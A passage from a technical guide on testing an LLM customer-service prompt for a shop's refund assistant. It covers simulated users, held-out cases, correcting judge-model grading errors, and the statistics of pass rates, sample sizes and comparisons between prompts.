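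### Simulated users

Fixed messages can't test a conversation, because the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, so developers often have another model play the customer. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests for an airline and a retailer.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators were too helpful. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers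 all at once. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user states a phone number before the agent asks, which removes the step the task was supposed to test. A simulator that did this would effectively remove the third scenario in the shop's table, where a deciding fact is missing.

Results also depend on which model simulates the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing this model shifted the same agent's success rate on retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points. They also recruited people in four countries to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, and 31% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five.

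Part of the second result is probably a statistical artefact. The researchers chose those tasks because all five attempts had failed, which happens about a third of the time on a task with a true success rate of 20%. The same effect can't explain the first result, because the average over all the retail tasks was about 68%, so chance alone should have raised the success rate on those tasks. Neither figure is precise, because there were only three tasks at each level.

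Averages over simulated users also hide differences between real ones. In the same study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real users. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the real ones. Real users more often misunderstood the task or followed it only partly. A developer who studies simulated failures may therefore fix the wrong problems.

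Telling a simulator to behave more like a person does not reliably make it do so. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks, the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. Checking a simulator is also hard. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made simulated users worse in ten ways, for example by telling them to approve broken work. Four existing methods for scoring simulators detected at most six of the ten, and some combined scores rose when the users approved broken work.

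Simulated users are still fast and repeatable, so they are useful for comparing versions of a prompt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set that covers easy and hard tasks in each area. For the shop, a few colleagues who haven't seen the prompt could each play several customers for an afternoon.

### Keeping some cases unseen

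When the heater case fails, the author may add the line "If a heater gives a shock, pass the case to staff." The heater case then passes, but a similar case about a toaster may still fail. The more often an author edits a prompt in response to particular cases, the less reliably its score on those cases predicts how it will do on new ones. The usual remedy is to set some cases aside and not look at them, or at the replies to them, until the prompt is finished.

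Tuning a prompt on the test cases can raise its score on them considerably. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a program that improves prompts automatically reached 95.3% accuracy when it received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't. Small working sets can also hide real differences between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that both got 16 of 24 development cases right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 unseen ones. Some of the gain from editing a prompt usually carries over to new cases. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on 24 tasks raised the average score on 500 tasks with new topics from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller improvement than on the original 24. Gains shrink like this partly because the prompt was picked as the best of several, which has this effect even if nobody tailored any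 of them to the original cases.

The shop could hold back a third of its cases from the prompt's author, taking some from every scenario. All versions of one situation have to stay in the same set, or the author will already have seen some of the held-back cases in different wording. If the author reads a failure in the held-back set and edits the prompt because of it, that case should move to the working set and a new one should replace it.

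### Near-duplicates and ageing sets

Microsoft's guide counts three rewordings of the same request as one prompt, and a change of context, such as higher stakes or missing information, as a new scenario. Rewordings tend to pass or fail together, so they add less evidence than their number suggests. If a set has n cases in groups of m rewordings, survey statistics gives the approximate number of independent cases that they are worth:

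effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the 30 injury reports are really six situations in five wordings each, and ρ is 0.8. They then provide as much information as 30 / 4.2, or about seven, independent cases. If seven independent cases all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 35%, compared with 10% if thirty pass. The rewordings are still useful for measuring sensitivity to wording, but the author should average over them and count each situation once.

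A good set also goes out of date. The shop may extend its deadline at Christmas, start selling furniture or attract customers from abroad. Unseen cases from the original source won't reveal this problem, because a prompt can keep doing well on them while getting worse on related but different tasks (*TextReg*, 2026). In *CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents in commercial use, software rebuilds the tests whenever the written policy changes. The set then stays fixed, so that all versions of the agent in that period are tested on the same cases.

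Cases that always pass can still reveal a regression, but they no longer help the author choose between two good prompts. hamel.dev suggests running such cases less often, or retiring them if they are expensive. Scores from before and after the set is revised aren't directly comparable, so the author should rerun the old prompt on the new set before claiming an improvement.

### Whether any finite set can cover open-ended use

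Customers can type anything, and no set contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible messages. The objection is correct about messages but weaker for scenarios, because most customers want one of a few things. We can even estimate how much of the traffic falls outside the list. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) gives the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for undiscovered species:

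chance that the next item is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of items

If the author sorts 200 randomly chosen emails by scenario and finds six scenarios that occur only once, the next email has about a 3% chance of belonging to a scenario the author has never seen. This estimate depends on how finely the author sorts. It would be 100% if every email counted as its own scenario, so the categories should separate only messages that need different handling. The estimate also assumes that future messages resemble the sample, and it doesn't measure how serious mistakes in the unseen scenarios would be. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that have occurred, but too rarely for a reliable test.

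A finite set of test cases supports a limited claim. In *CARE*, the claim is roughly that the agent passed a given share of these cases under this version of the policy. The claim also requires that the cases cover the important branches of the policy, that the expected answers agree with the rules in force, and that simulated users act only on what they have seen. *CARE* doesn't extend such a result to satisfaction among real customers, and compares versions on live traffic for that. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) similarly limits its customer-service scores to its 132 cases and doesn't apply them to customer service in general.

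By contrast, a single failure, such as refusing a refund for the heater that gave someone a shock, reveals a fault even if the tests don't cover everything customers may ask. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also recommends recording which conditions the tests covered and which they didn't. The prompt's author can't prepare the right answers for the estimated 3% of the shop's messages that are unfamiliar, but can test whether the assistant passes such messages to staff or makes up a rule. The test could use a dozen deliberately odd messages, such as a question about returning a wedding present to a different branch.

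## Grading the outputs

The pass rates in the last section were calculated as if every verdict were correct. Graders make mistakes, so a tester who wants the true pass rate has to find out how often they do.

### Programs, people and judge models

A program is the best grader for facts that software can look up. If the shop's assistant issues refunds itself, a few lines of code can check that the database contains one refund of the right amount, and they will always give the same verdict on the same data. Programs are worse at grading free text. A search for the word "refund" would pass "Sorry, we can't refund this", and a search for one exact sentence would fail a correct reply that was worded differently. Rewording a prompt may also change the phrasing of correct replies, so rigid matching can make the prompt look more sensitive to wording than it is.

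A fixed check may fail a solution that is better than the expected one. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result.

A person who knows the refund policy can grade any reply, including its tone, but people are slow, expensive and not fully consistent. Ma and colleagues had three experts grade the same 100 agent runs from *MM-ToolSandBox*, and any two of them agreed on about 89%.

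A judge model with a list of criteria can grade freely worded outputs at little cost. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that their best judge set-up matched or beat a small group of non-experts in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But a judge model can favour models from its own family. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, a Qwen judge gave higher pass rates than a Gemini judge did, by 6.8 points for agents built on Qwen models and 1.3 points for other agents.

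Most products need a mixture of graders. In Anthropic's example of a refund agent, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and resolved the ticket, while a judge model checks that it explained the outcome clearly. Ma and colleagues also used both code and a judge model. Their code compared the final state of the database with the expected one and gave partial credit. In tests of two leading models, about half of the runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on this comparison still failed the judge's criteria, for example because the agent had entered a wrong detail or changed something it shouldn't have.

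### Turning "helpful" into something people grade alike

Suppose the shop wants "helpful" replies, and two employees grade this one:

> Sorry to hear that! Unfortunately the 30 days have passed, so we can't refund the lamp.

One employee passes the reply because it is polite and applies the rule, while the other fails it because the assistant never asked whether the lamp was faulty. A judge model given only the word "helpful" as its criterion may apply either standard, and may not apply the same one each time.

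The author can ask both employees for their reasons and turn these into statements that anyone can check against the text:

- The reply tells the customer whether they can have a refund, or asks for the fact that decides it.
- It doesn't refuse a late return before finding out whether the item is faulty.
- If it offers a refund, it explains how to send the item back.
- Every rule, date and amount in it comes from the policy or from the customer's message.

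Microsoft recommends checking that two reviewers apply a grading statement the same way, that it separates good replies from weak ones, and that it works on replies other than the ones it was based on. Reviewers would agree on whether "The reply is in English" is true, but the statement probably wouldn't separate good replies from weak ones. Microsoft leaves qualities such as tone to human graders, who should have examples of good and weak replies for comparison.

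When nearly every reply passes, two graders will agree most of the time even if they aren't reading carefully. If each employee passed a random 90% of the replies, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa discounts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two employees who each pass 90% of the replies would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The three experts who graded agent runs had an average kappa of 0.78.

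It makes sense to begin with all four statements in one judge prompt and to ask about each one separately only if this improves agreement with human grades. Dev and colleagues tested something similar on student essays, two sets of biology tasks and attempts to extract harmful content from models. Their best method gave the judge a single rubric, which cut its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with their baseline judges. Breaking the criteria into smaller ones consistently did worse than simpler methods. Those tasks required a numerical score close to an expert's, so the result may not apply to pass-or-fail statements about a refund.

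### How grading errors distort a pass rate

Let p be the true pass rate, s the share of good replies that the grader passes, and f the share of bad replies that it passes by mistake. The measured rate is then

observed pass rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If 90% of a prompt's outputs are acceptable (p = 0.90), and the grader passes 95% of acceptable outputs (s = 0.95) and 20% of unacceptable ones (f = 0.20), the expected pass rate is 0.855 + 0.020 = 0.875, which makes the prompt look worse than it is. With the same grader, a prompt with p = 0.50 would score 0.575 and look better than it is. At p = 0.80, the two kinds of grading error cancel out.

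Grading errors don't cancel when the author compares two prompts. Each point of real improvement raises the observed rate by s − f, or 0.75 points, so a rise from 90% to 94% appears as a rise of only 3 points.

If we know s and f, we can solve the equation for p:

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

In this example, the correction gives (0.875 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.90, the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

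The correction gives a better total but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. This matters most when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies (2%) are bad, the same grader flags 16 of them, but it also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 good ones. About 75% of the flagged replies (49 out of 65) are actually good. Someone who reads only those 65 still finds most of the bad replies with far less work than reading all 1,000. But the shop can't use this grader alone to enforce a rule such as "no failures on injury reports". Even if the assistant handled 30 injury reports perfectly, there would be a 79% chance that the grader flagged at least one.

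### Estimating the error rates

To estimate s and f, the author grades a random sample of replies by hand, without looking at the judge's verdicts, and then compares the grades with the verdicts. Suppose 180 of 200 replies are good, and the judge passes 171 of those and 4 of the 20 bad ones. Then s is 171/180 = 0.95 and f is 4/20 = 0.20. Grading only the replies the judge failed would show how many of them were good, but not how many bad replies it passed.

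These estimates are themselves uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/b + p² · s(1 − s)/g] / (s − f)²

Here, o is the observed pass rate on n replies that only the judge has graded, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad replies in the hand-graded sample. If the judge grades 1,000 further replies and passes 87.5% of them, the 95% interval for the corrected rate is 90% plus or minus 5 points. Without the correction, the author would report 87.5% plus or minus 2 points, a narrower range that excludes the true value.

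Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 hand-graded outputs are enough for an interval 10 points wide. But the example is an extreme case, because its corrected pass rate is zero. If their judge had passed 70% of the outputs instead of 30%, the formula above would require about 540 hand-graded outputs.

The hand grades alone would have given the shop 90% plus or minus 4 points, which is slightly more precise than the corrected estimate. So this judge adds nothing for a single measurement. A method called PPI++ makes better use of the hand grades and the judge's grades together. It starts with the pass rate in the hand-graded sample, then takes the judge's pass rate on the other replies minus its pass rate on that sample, and adds a fraction of this difference. The fraction is small if the judge is poor. With the shop's figures, the margin would be about 3 points.

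The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the author can estimate s and f once and reuse them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, and the researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Similarly, the shop could use one hand-graded sample to correct the results of its next five prompts. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of good outputs changes, as long as s and f stay the same.

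### When the error rates change

The results of Ma and colleagues show how much the choice of judge matters. They compared several judges with the majority verdict of their three experts on 100 runs. The last column below applies the correction to the pass rate of the best agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, on all 258 scenarios:

| Judge | Good runs passed | Bad runs passed | Agent's pass rate | Corrected |
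|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73% | 4% | 48.8% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 16% | 53.5% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 93% | 18% | 58.5% | 54% |

Ma and colleagues chose the strictest of the three judges as their main one and reported that even the best agent succeeds less than half the time. They call this figure a lower bound, and all three corrected rates are above 50%. However, the corrected rates are no closer together than the uncorrected ones. The hand-graded sample has only 44 good runs, so the 95% interval for the first corrected rate runs from about 50% to 81%. Only 20 of the 100 runs came from this agent, and the judges may make different mistakes on its runs than on those of other agents.

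Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a test on biology questions in which correcting the judge's verdicts made the estimate worse. The small model Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. After correction with one shared set of error rates, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09), but it did better with Qwen's (0.38). The correction formula divides by s − f, so a small value magnifies every error. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ with separate hand grades correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

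Two versions of one prompt probably differ less than two models do, but comparing them carries a similar danger. If an edit makes the assistant's replies longer and more confident, the judge may miss more mistakes. An edit can also remove the obvious failures and leave the subtle ones, such as miscounted days, which raises f even though the prompt has improved. When a decision depends on a difference of a few points, the author should hand-grade some replies from both versions.

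### How much a judge's verdicts vary

A judge model can give different grades to the same output, for the same reasons that the assistant's outputs vary. To measure this, Ma and colleagues saved the agents' runs and had the judge grade them three times. The standard deviation of the pass rate was 0.95 points for GPT-5.4's runs and 0.79 for Kimi K2.6's, and the highest and lowest pass rates were less than 2 points apart.

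Repeating only the grading produced almost as much variation as repeating the agents' runs as well, so much of the variation between rounds may come from the grading. For Kimi, the grading alone varied slightly more than the whole process, which suggests that three repetitions are too few for a precise figure. As with repeated agent runs, the total can stay stable while individual verdicts change. A standard deviation of 0.95 points is what we would expect if 24 of the 258 verdicts were coin tosses and the rest never changed.

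Rewording the judge's instructions causes further changes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judge models on 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge graded every item twice with one wording and twice with another. One pair of instructions asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings, which gives the loss due to rewording:

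| Task | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two replies | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Much of the first figure comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers counted only whether a rating was at least 4, the loss fell to 7.4 points. This is a good reason to ask a judge whether a reply meets a stated criterion instead of for a score.

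A small loss doesn't always indicate a stable judge. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash lost almost nothing when the researchers reworded the summary task, but only because its ratings were already inconsistent. It gave the same rating to an identical prompt just 63% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left judges with low self-agreement out of the averages. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero, so a high temperature didn't cause this inconsistency.

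A judge's consistency also depends on how it is run. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its summary ratings 99.8% of the time when the researchers called it directly, but only 68% of the time when it graded batches of 50 items inside an agent program. The shop should measure its judge's consistency in the set-up it will use for testing.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tried five wordings of each judge prompt with five models, on 12 datasets and six kinds of grading task. With the wording fixed and the temperature near zero, repeated verdicts had a kappa of 0.89. Across wordings, kappa fell to 0.24 according to their text, though the values in their results table average 0.40. Ten people who graded with the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

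The two studies' results are more alike than they appear, because kappa falls steeply when nearly all verdicts are the same, as they often are for questions like "Is the response understandable?" On yes-or-no tasks, the original wording gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time, which is similar to the results in *JudgeSense*. On rating scales, it matched the majority only 44% of the time.

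Subasic and colleagues also found that repeating one wording at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of just 0.39, so in their tests random sampling reduced consistency about as much as rewording did. That would be worrying for developers whose judge model doesn't let them lower the temperature, but a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, did better. It was the only judge in *JudgeSense* that ran at its default temperature, and it repeated 99% of its true-or-false verdicts and 92% of its summary ratings.

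Different wordings can also change which model appears to be best. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the correctness of their answers on one dataset, and the ranking differed in 43% of the comparisons between wordings. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed.

Bellibatlu and colleagues' remedy is to combine the verdicts from all five wordings. Keeping only the verdicts that more than half of the wordings agreed on raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42–0.49 to 0.55–0.63. Part of this gain comes from discarding difficult cases, since 41% of the items with rating scales had no majority verdict. Averaging the five scores, which keeps every item, gave correlations of 0.54–0.55. The researchers acknowledge that calling the judge five times with a single wording might have helped as much. Using several judge models may add less than expected, because they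 tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

### Testing the judge's own prompt

The instructions for a judge model are also a prompt, and they can fail in the same ways as the assistant's prompt. Testing them requires a grader, and if that grader is a third model, its prompt needs testing too.

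Human grades end this regress. The author can measure how often the judge's verdicts match those of people who know the refund policy, on replies like the ones it will grade, without having to prove that the judge's instructions are well written. The author can use some of the hand-graded replies to improve the judge's prompt and set the rest aside to estimate s and f. The shop can reuse the same grades to test a new judge prompt or model, but it needs some new grades if it changes the assistant's prompt, because the assistant will write different replies.

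Agreement with people limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because people also make mistakes, including when they design tests for judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew their first version of *JudgeSense* after reviewers found faults. The correct answer always came first in its two-way comparisons, so a judge that always chose "A" looked perfect. One instruction also accidentally reversed the meaning of yes and no.

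A comparison with human grades also can't show that a judge is better than the people who did the grading. If both employees overlook that a return is a day late and the judge grades the case correctly, the comparison counts the judge as wrong. The author should therefore read every case in which the judge and the employees disagree. Some disagreements will be the judge's mistakes, some will be the employees', and others will come from an ambiguous statement. When a statement is ambiguous, whoever decides the shop's refund policy has to choose a reading, and the author rewrites the statement to match.

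## How many test cases and runs are needed to compare prompts

Even with perfect grading, a pass rate from 100 test cases would differ from the rate among all customers, because other cases, or another run of the same cases, would have given a different result. Evaluators can calculate the likely size of this error and use it to decide whether to spend money on new cases or on repeated runs.

### Two sources of error in a pass rate

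Suppose the author draws n messages at random from what customers send and runs each one K times. The results for one message can differ from the prompt's overall average because the message is unusually easy or hard, or because its runs were lucky or unlucky. Let B be the variance of p(x) between messages. A single run scores 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(x)(1 − p(x)). Let W be the average of this quantity over all messages. Averaging K runs divides W by K, and averaging n independent messages divides the total by n:

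variance of the pass rate = B/n + W/(nK)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this formula for tests of language models. The standard error is the square root of the variance. In a large test, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time.

For pass-or-fail results, B + W equals the average success probability times one minus itself. A prompt that averages 80% could therefore have B = 0.10 and W = 0.06, which gives these standard errors:

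| Cases | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

Repeating the 100 cases can't bring the error below 3.2 points, because repeats don't reduce B/n. New cases reduce both terms, so adding them is usually the better way to improve an estimate of overall performance. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a B five times as large as W. Running 100 cases four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten cases 40 times each.

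Their intraclass correlation, B / (B + W), is 0.625 here, so repeats can remove at most 37.5% of the variance of a single round.

A common mistake is to treat 1,000 replies to 100 messages as 1,000 independent results. In the example this gives a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 3.3. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that makes this mistake, although the intervals they report are wide enough to have come from the correct calculation. The safe method is to average the runs of each case, then compute the standard error from the n averages.

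The opposite mistake is to run the whole set several times and report only the spread between rounds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that this spread leaves out the error from the choice of questions. It is the right measure only if the tester cares about no questions outside the set, which was the assumption behind the earlier SWE-bench calculation.

Each scenario contributes its variance, multiplied by the square of its traffic share, to the variance of a weighted pass rate. In the shop's earlier test, the weighted rate was 93.9%. Its standard error is at most about 2.4 points, so the test can't show whether the prompt meets the 95% target. About half of the variance of the weighted rate comes from the 20 ordinary returns, because they represent 55% of the traffic.

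Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce W. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, probabilities above 0.5 become 1 and those below become 0. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run stays at 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

### Comparing two prompts on the same cases

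When both prompts answer the same messages, a hard message lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Let D be the variance, between messages, of the true difference in success probability. The variance of the measured difference is then

D/n + (W_old + W_new)/(nK)

Suppose W is 0.06 for both prompts and D is 0.02. With 100 cases per prompt, the standard errors of the difference are:

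| | One run of each case | Ten runs of each case |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases for each prompt | 5.7 points | 4.6 |
| The same cases for both | 3.7 | 1.8 |

In a paired comparison, repeats halve the error, because most of the error left after pairing comes from the randomness of the runs. The reason to prefer new cases over repeats is therefore much weaker when comparing prompts than when measuring one.

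Wang found the same pattern in more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models that each solve about half must be 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

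Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, in tests with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single model's score. The refund example fits this rule, with standard errors of 3.7 and 4.0 points. These results come from comparing models, and two versions of one prompt will often be more alike. The results also have exceptions, such as one coding test at a temperature of 0.2, where the differences between questions mattered more than the randomness of the answers.

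With one run per case, only the cases where the two prompts get different verdicts help show which prompt is better. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* counts these cases for automatically improved prompts. On 42 instruction-following tasks, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 12 correct answers and lost 2. On 393 general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini gained 31 and lost 23. A sign test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if gains and losses were equally likely. It would occur 1.3% of the time for the GPT-4.1 Mini result and about a third of the time for the GPT-4o-mini result.

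If the same prompt is run twice on 100 cases, some verdicts will change, about 12 when W = 0.06 (2W × 100). A case that passes under the old prompt and fails under the new one may therefore have failed by chance, so it makes sense to rerun it several times under both prompts before blaming the new wording.

### Planning a comparison of two refund prompts

Suppose the author rewrites the refund prompt and wants to know whether the new version is better overall. Miller gives a formula for the number of cases needed to detect a true difference δ:

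n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + (W_old + W_new)/K) / δ²

With the variances above, and the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection as in the SWE-bench calculation, the required numbers are:

| True difference | Cases, one run each | Cases, five runs each | Cases, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,220 | 384 | 279 |
| 5 points | 440 | 138 | 101 |
| 10 points | 110 | 35 | 26 |

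If the shop runs each of its 140 cases five times under both prompts, it can expect to detect a difference of about 5 points in the unweighted pass rate. With one run each, the smallest difference it can expect to detect is about 9 points. With only 24 cases run once, it could reliably detect only a difference of 21 points or more, so it isn't surprising that the two prompts in *More Debate, Same Evidence* tied on their 24 development cases.

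To plan the test, the author needs rough values of D and W from an earlier test or a pilot of perhaps 30 cases run five times under each prompt. The author estimates W for each prompt by averaging p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1) over the cases, where p is the observed pass rate for a case. The variance of the observed differences overestimates D because it includes random variation from the runs, so the author subtracts (W_old + W_new)/K. For example, if that variance is 0.044, W_old + W_new is 0.12 and K is 5, D is 0.044 − 0.12/5 = 0.02. When Wang left out this kind of correction with five answers per question, the estimate of D was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions. The same problem affects the intraclass correlation, which Mustahsan and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions as 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64.

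Grading errors increase the number of cases and runs needed. With the judge from the previous section's example, a true difference of 5 points would appear as 3.75, and the judge's random mistakes would increase W. If those mistakes are independent from run to run, the single-run comparison needs about 1,220 cases instead of 440.

An edit aimed at one scenario can be tested with far fewer cases if they all come from that scenario. Suppose the author adds "Ask whether the item is faulty before refusing a late return", and this raises the success probability from 0.3 to 0.9 in a scenario that makes up 10% of the cases. The overall rate rises by 6 points, and detecting that in the whole set takes about 370 cases with one run each. Within the scenario, the difference is 60 points, and the formula gives seven cases. The formula is rough for so few cases, but 15 would probably be plenty. The rest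 of the set is useful for checking that the new line hasn't broken anything else.

### What cases and runs cost

Running 140 cases five times under each of two prompts produces 1,400 replies to grade. If running both prompts once on a case costs 2p, including the judge, the comparison costs £14. Writing and checking the cases, at £2 each, costs £280.

For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of runs per case is

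K = √( (W_old + W_new)/D × cost of a case / cost of a run of both prompts )

With these figures, K is about 24, but the shop will reuse its cases. If it spreads the cost of writing them over 20 comparisons, each case costs 10p per comparison and K falls to between five and six. If unused cases are already available for free, the author should run each of them once before repeating any.

Large public tests are much more expensive. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) cites a cost of over $10,000 to run one model through HELM, a broad collection of tests. The paper's method selects 100 questions whose results predict the rest, and on the knowledge test MMLU these estimated the full score with an average error under 2%. The selection relies on patterns in which questions models get right together, and it can fail when those patterns are accidental. A shop with a new set of cases has no earlier results in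 which to find such patterns.

### Cases that share a source

All these formulas assume that cases are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of breaking this assumption, using school mathematics problems in which each template generates many variants. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Adding variants helps little when there are so few templates, since going from five to ten problems per template lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

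Some shared sources matter less than this. SWE-bench tasks come from 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project are only slightly alike. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 random ones.

When groups are the same size, the prompt's author can average the results within each group and treat each average as one case. For groups of unequal size, Miller gives a general formula that multiplies the deviations from the overall mean for each pair of cases in the same group, then adds the products. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one.

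This correction needs a reasonable number of groups. With ten templates, Qiu's intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Coverage would be worse for the shop's 30 injury reports, which describe only six distinct situations. Qiu instead takes the correlation ρ within groups from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), the square root of the divisor in the earlier formula for near-duplicates. This makes the interval for the injury reports about twice as wide. When comparing two prompts, ρ should be the correlation within groups of the differences between their scores, which may be lower than that of the scores themselves.

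### Small sets and pass rates near 100%

The usual 95% confidence interval, the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the error follows a bell curve. This is a poor assumption for small test sets, especially when nearly every case passes. The interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105% if 19 of 20 cases pass, and it has zero width if all 20 pass.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Resampling the questions by computer, a popular alternative called the bootstrap, also gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend two better methods for independent questions. One is the Wilson interval, where r is the observed rate and z is 1.96:

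( r + z²/2n ± z · √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 76% to 99% after 19 passes out of 20, and 84% to 100% after 20 out of 20. Another method assumes that, before testing, every success rate is equally likely. After S passes in n cases, the rate then has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. The middle 95% of that distribution is almost the same as the Wilson interval in both examples.

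Miller recommends the bell-curve method, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands of questions. Miller's examples have between 164 and nearly 10,000, so the disagreement is mostly about test size. A prompt's author usually has far fewer test cases and hopes for a pass rate near 100%, conditions in which the method is least reliable. If the true pass rate is 98%, a test of 100 cases will show no failures 13% of the time, and the method would then give an interval of 100% plus or minus zero.

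The Wilson formula assumes one run per case. With repeated runs, using the average pass rate and keeping n as the number of cases gives an interval that is somewhat too wide but safe. For small paired comparisons with one run per case, the exact sign test doesn't rely on a bell-curve approximation.

### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

Suppose the author writes 20 versions of the refund prompt with identical success probabilities on every case, and runs each version once on the same 100 cases. Case difficulty affects all 20 scores equally, so they differ only because of random variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of √(0.06/100), or 2.45 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt looks about 4.6 points better than it is. With five versions the bias is 2.8 points, and with 100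 it is 6.1.

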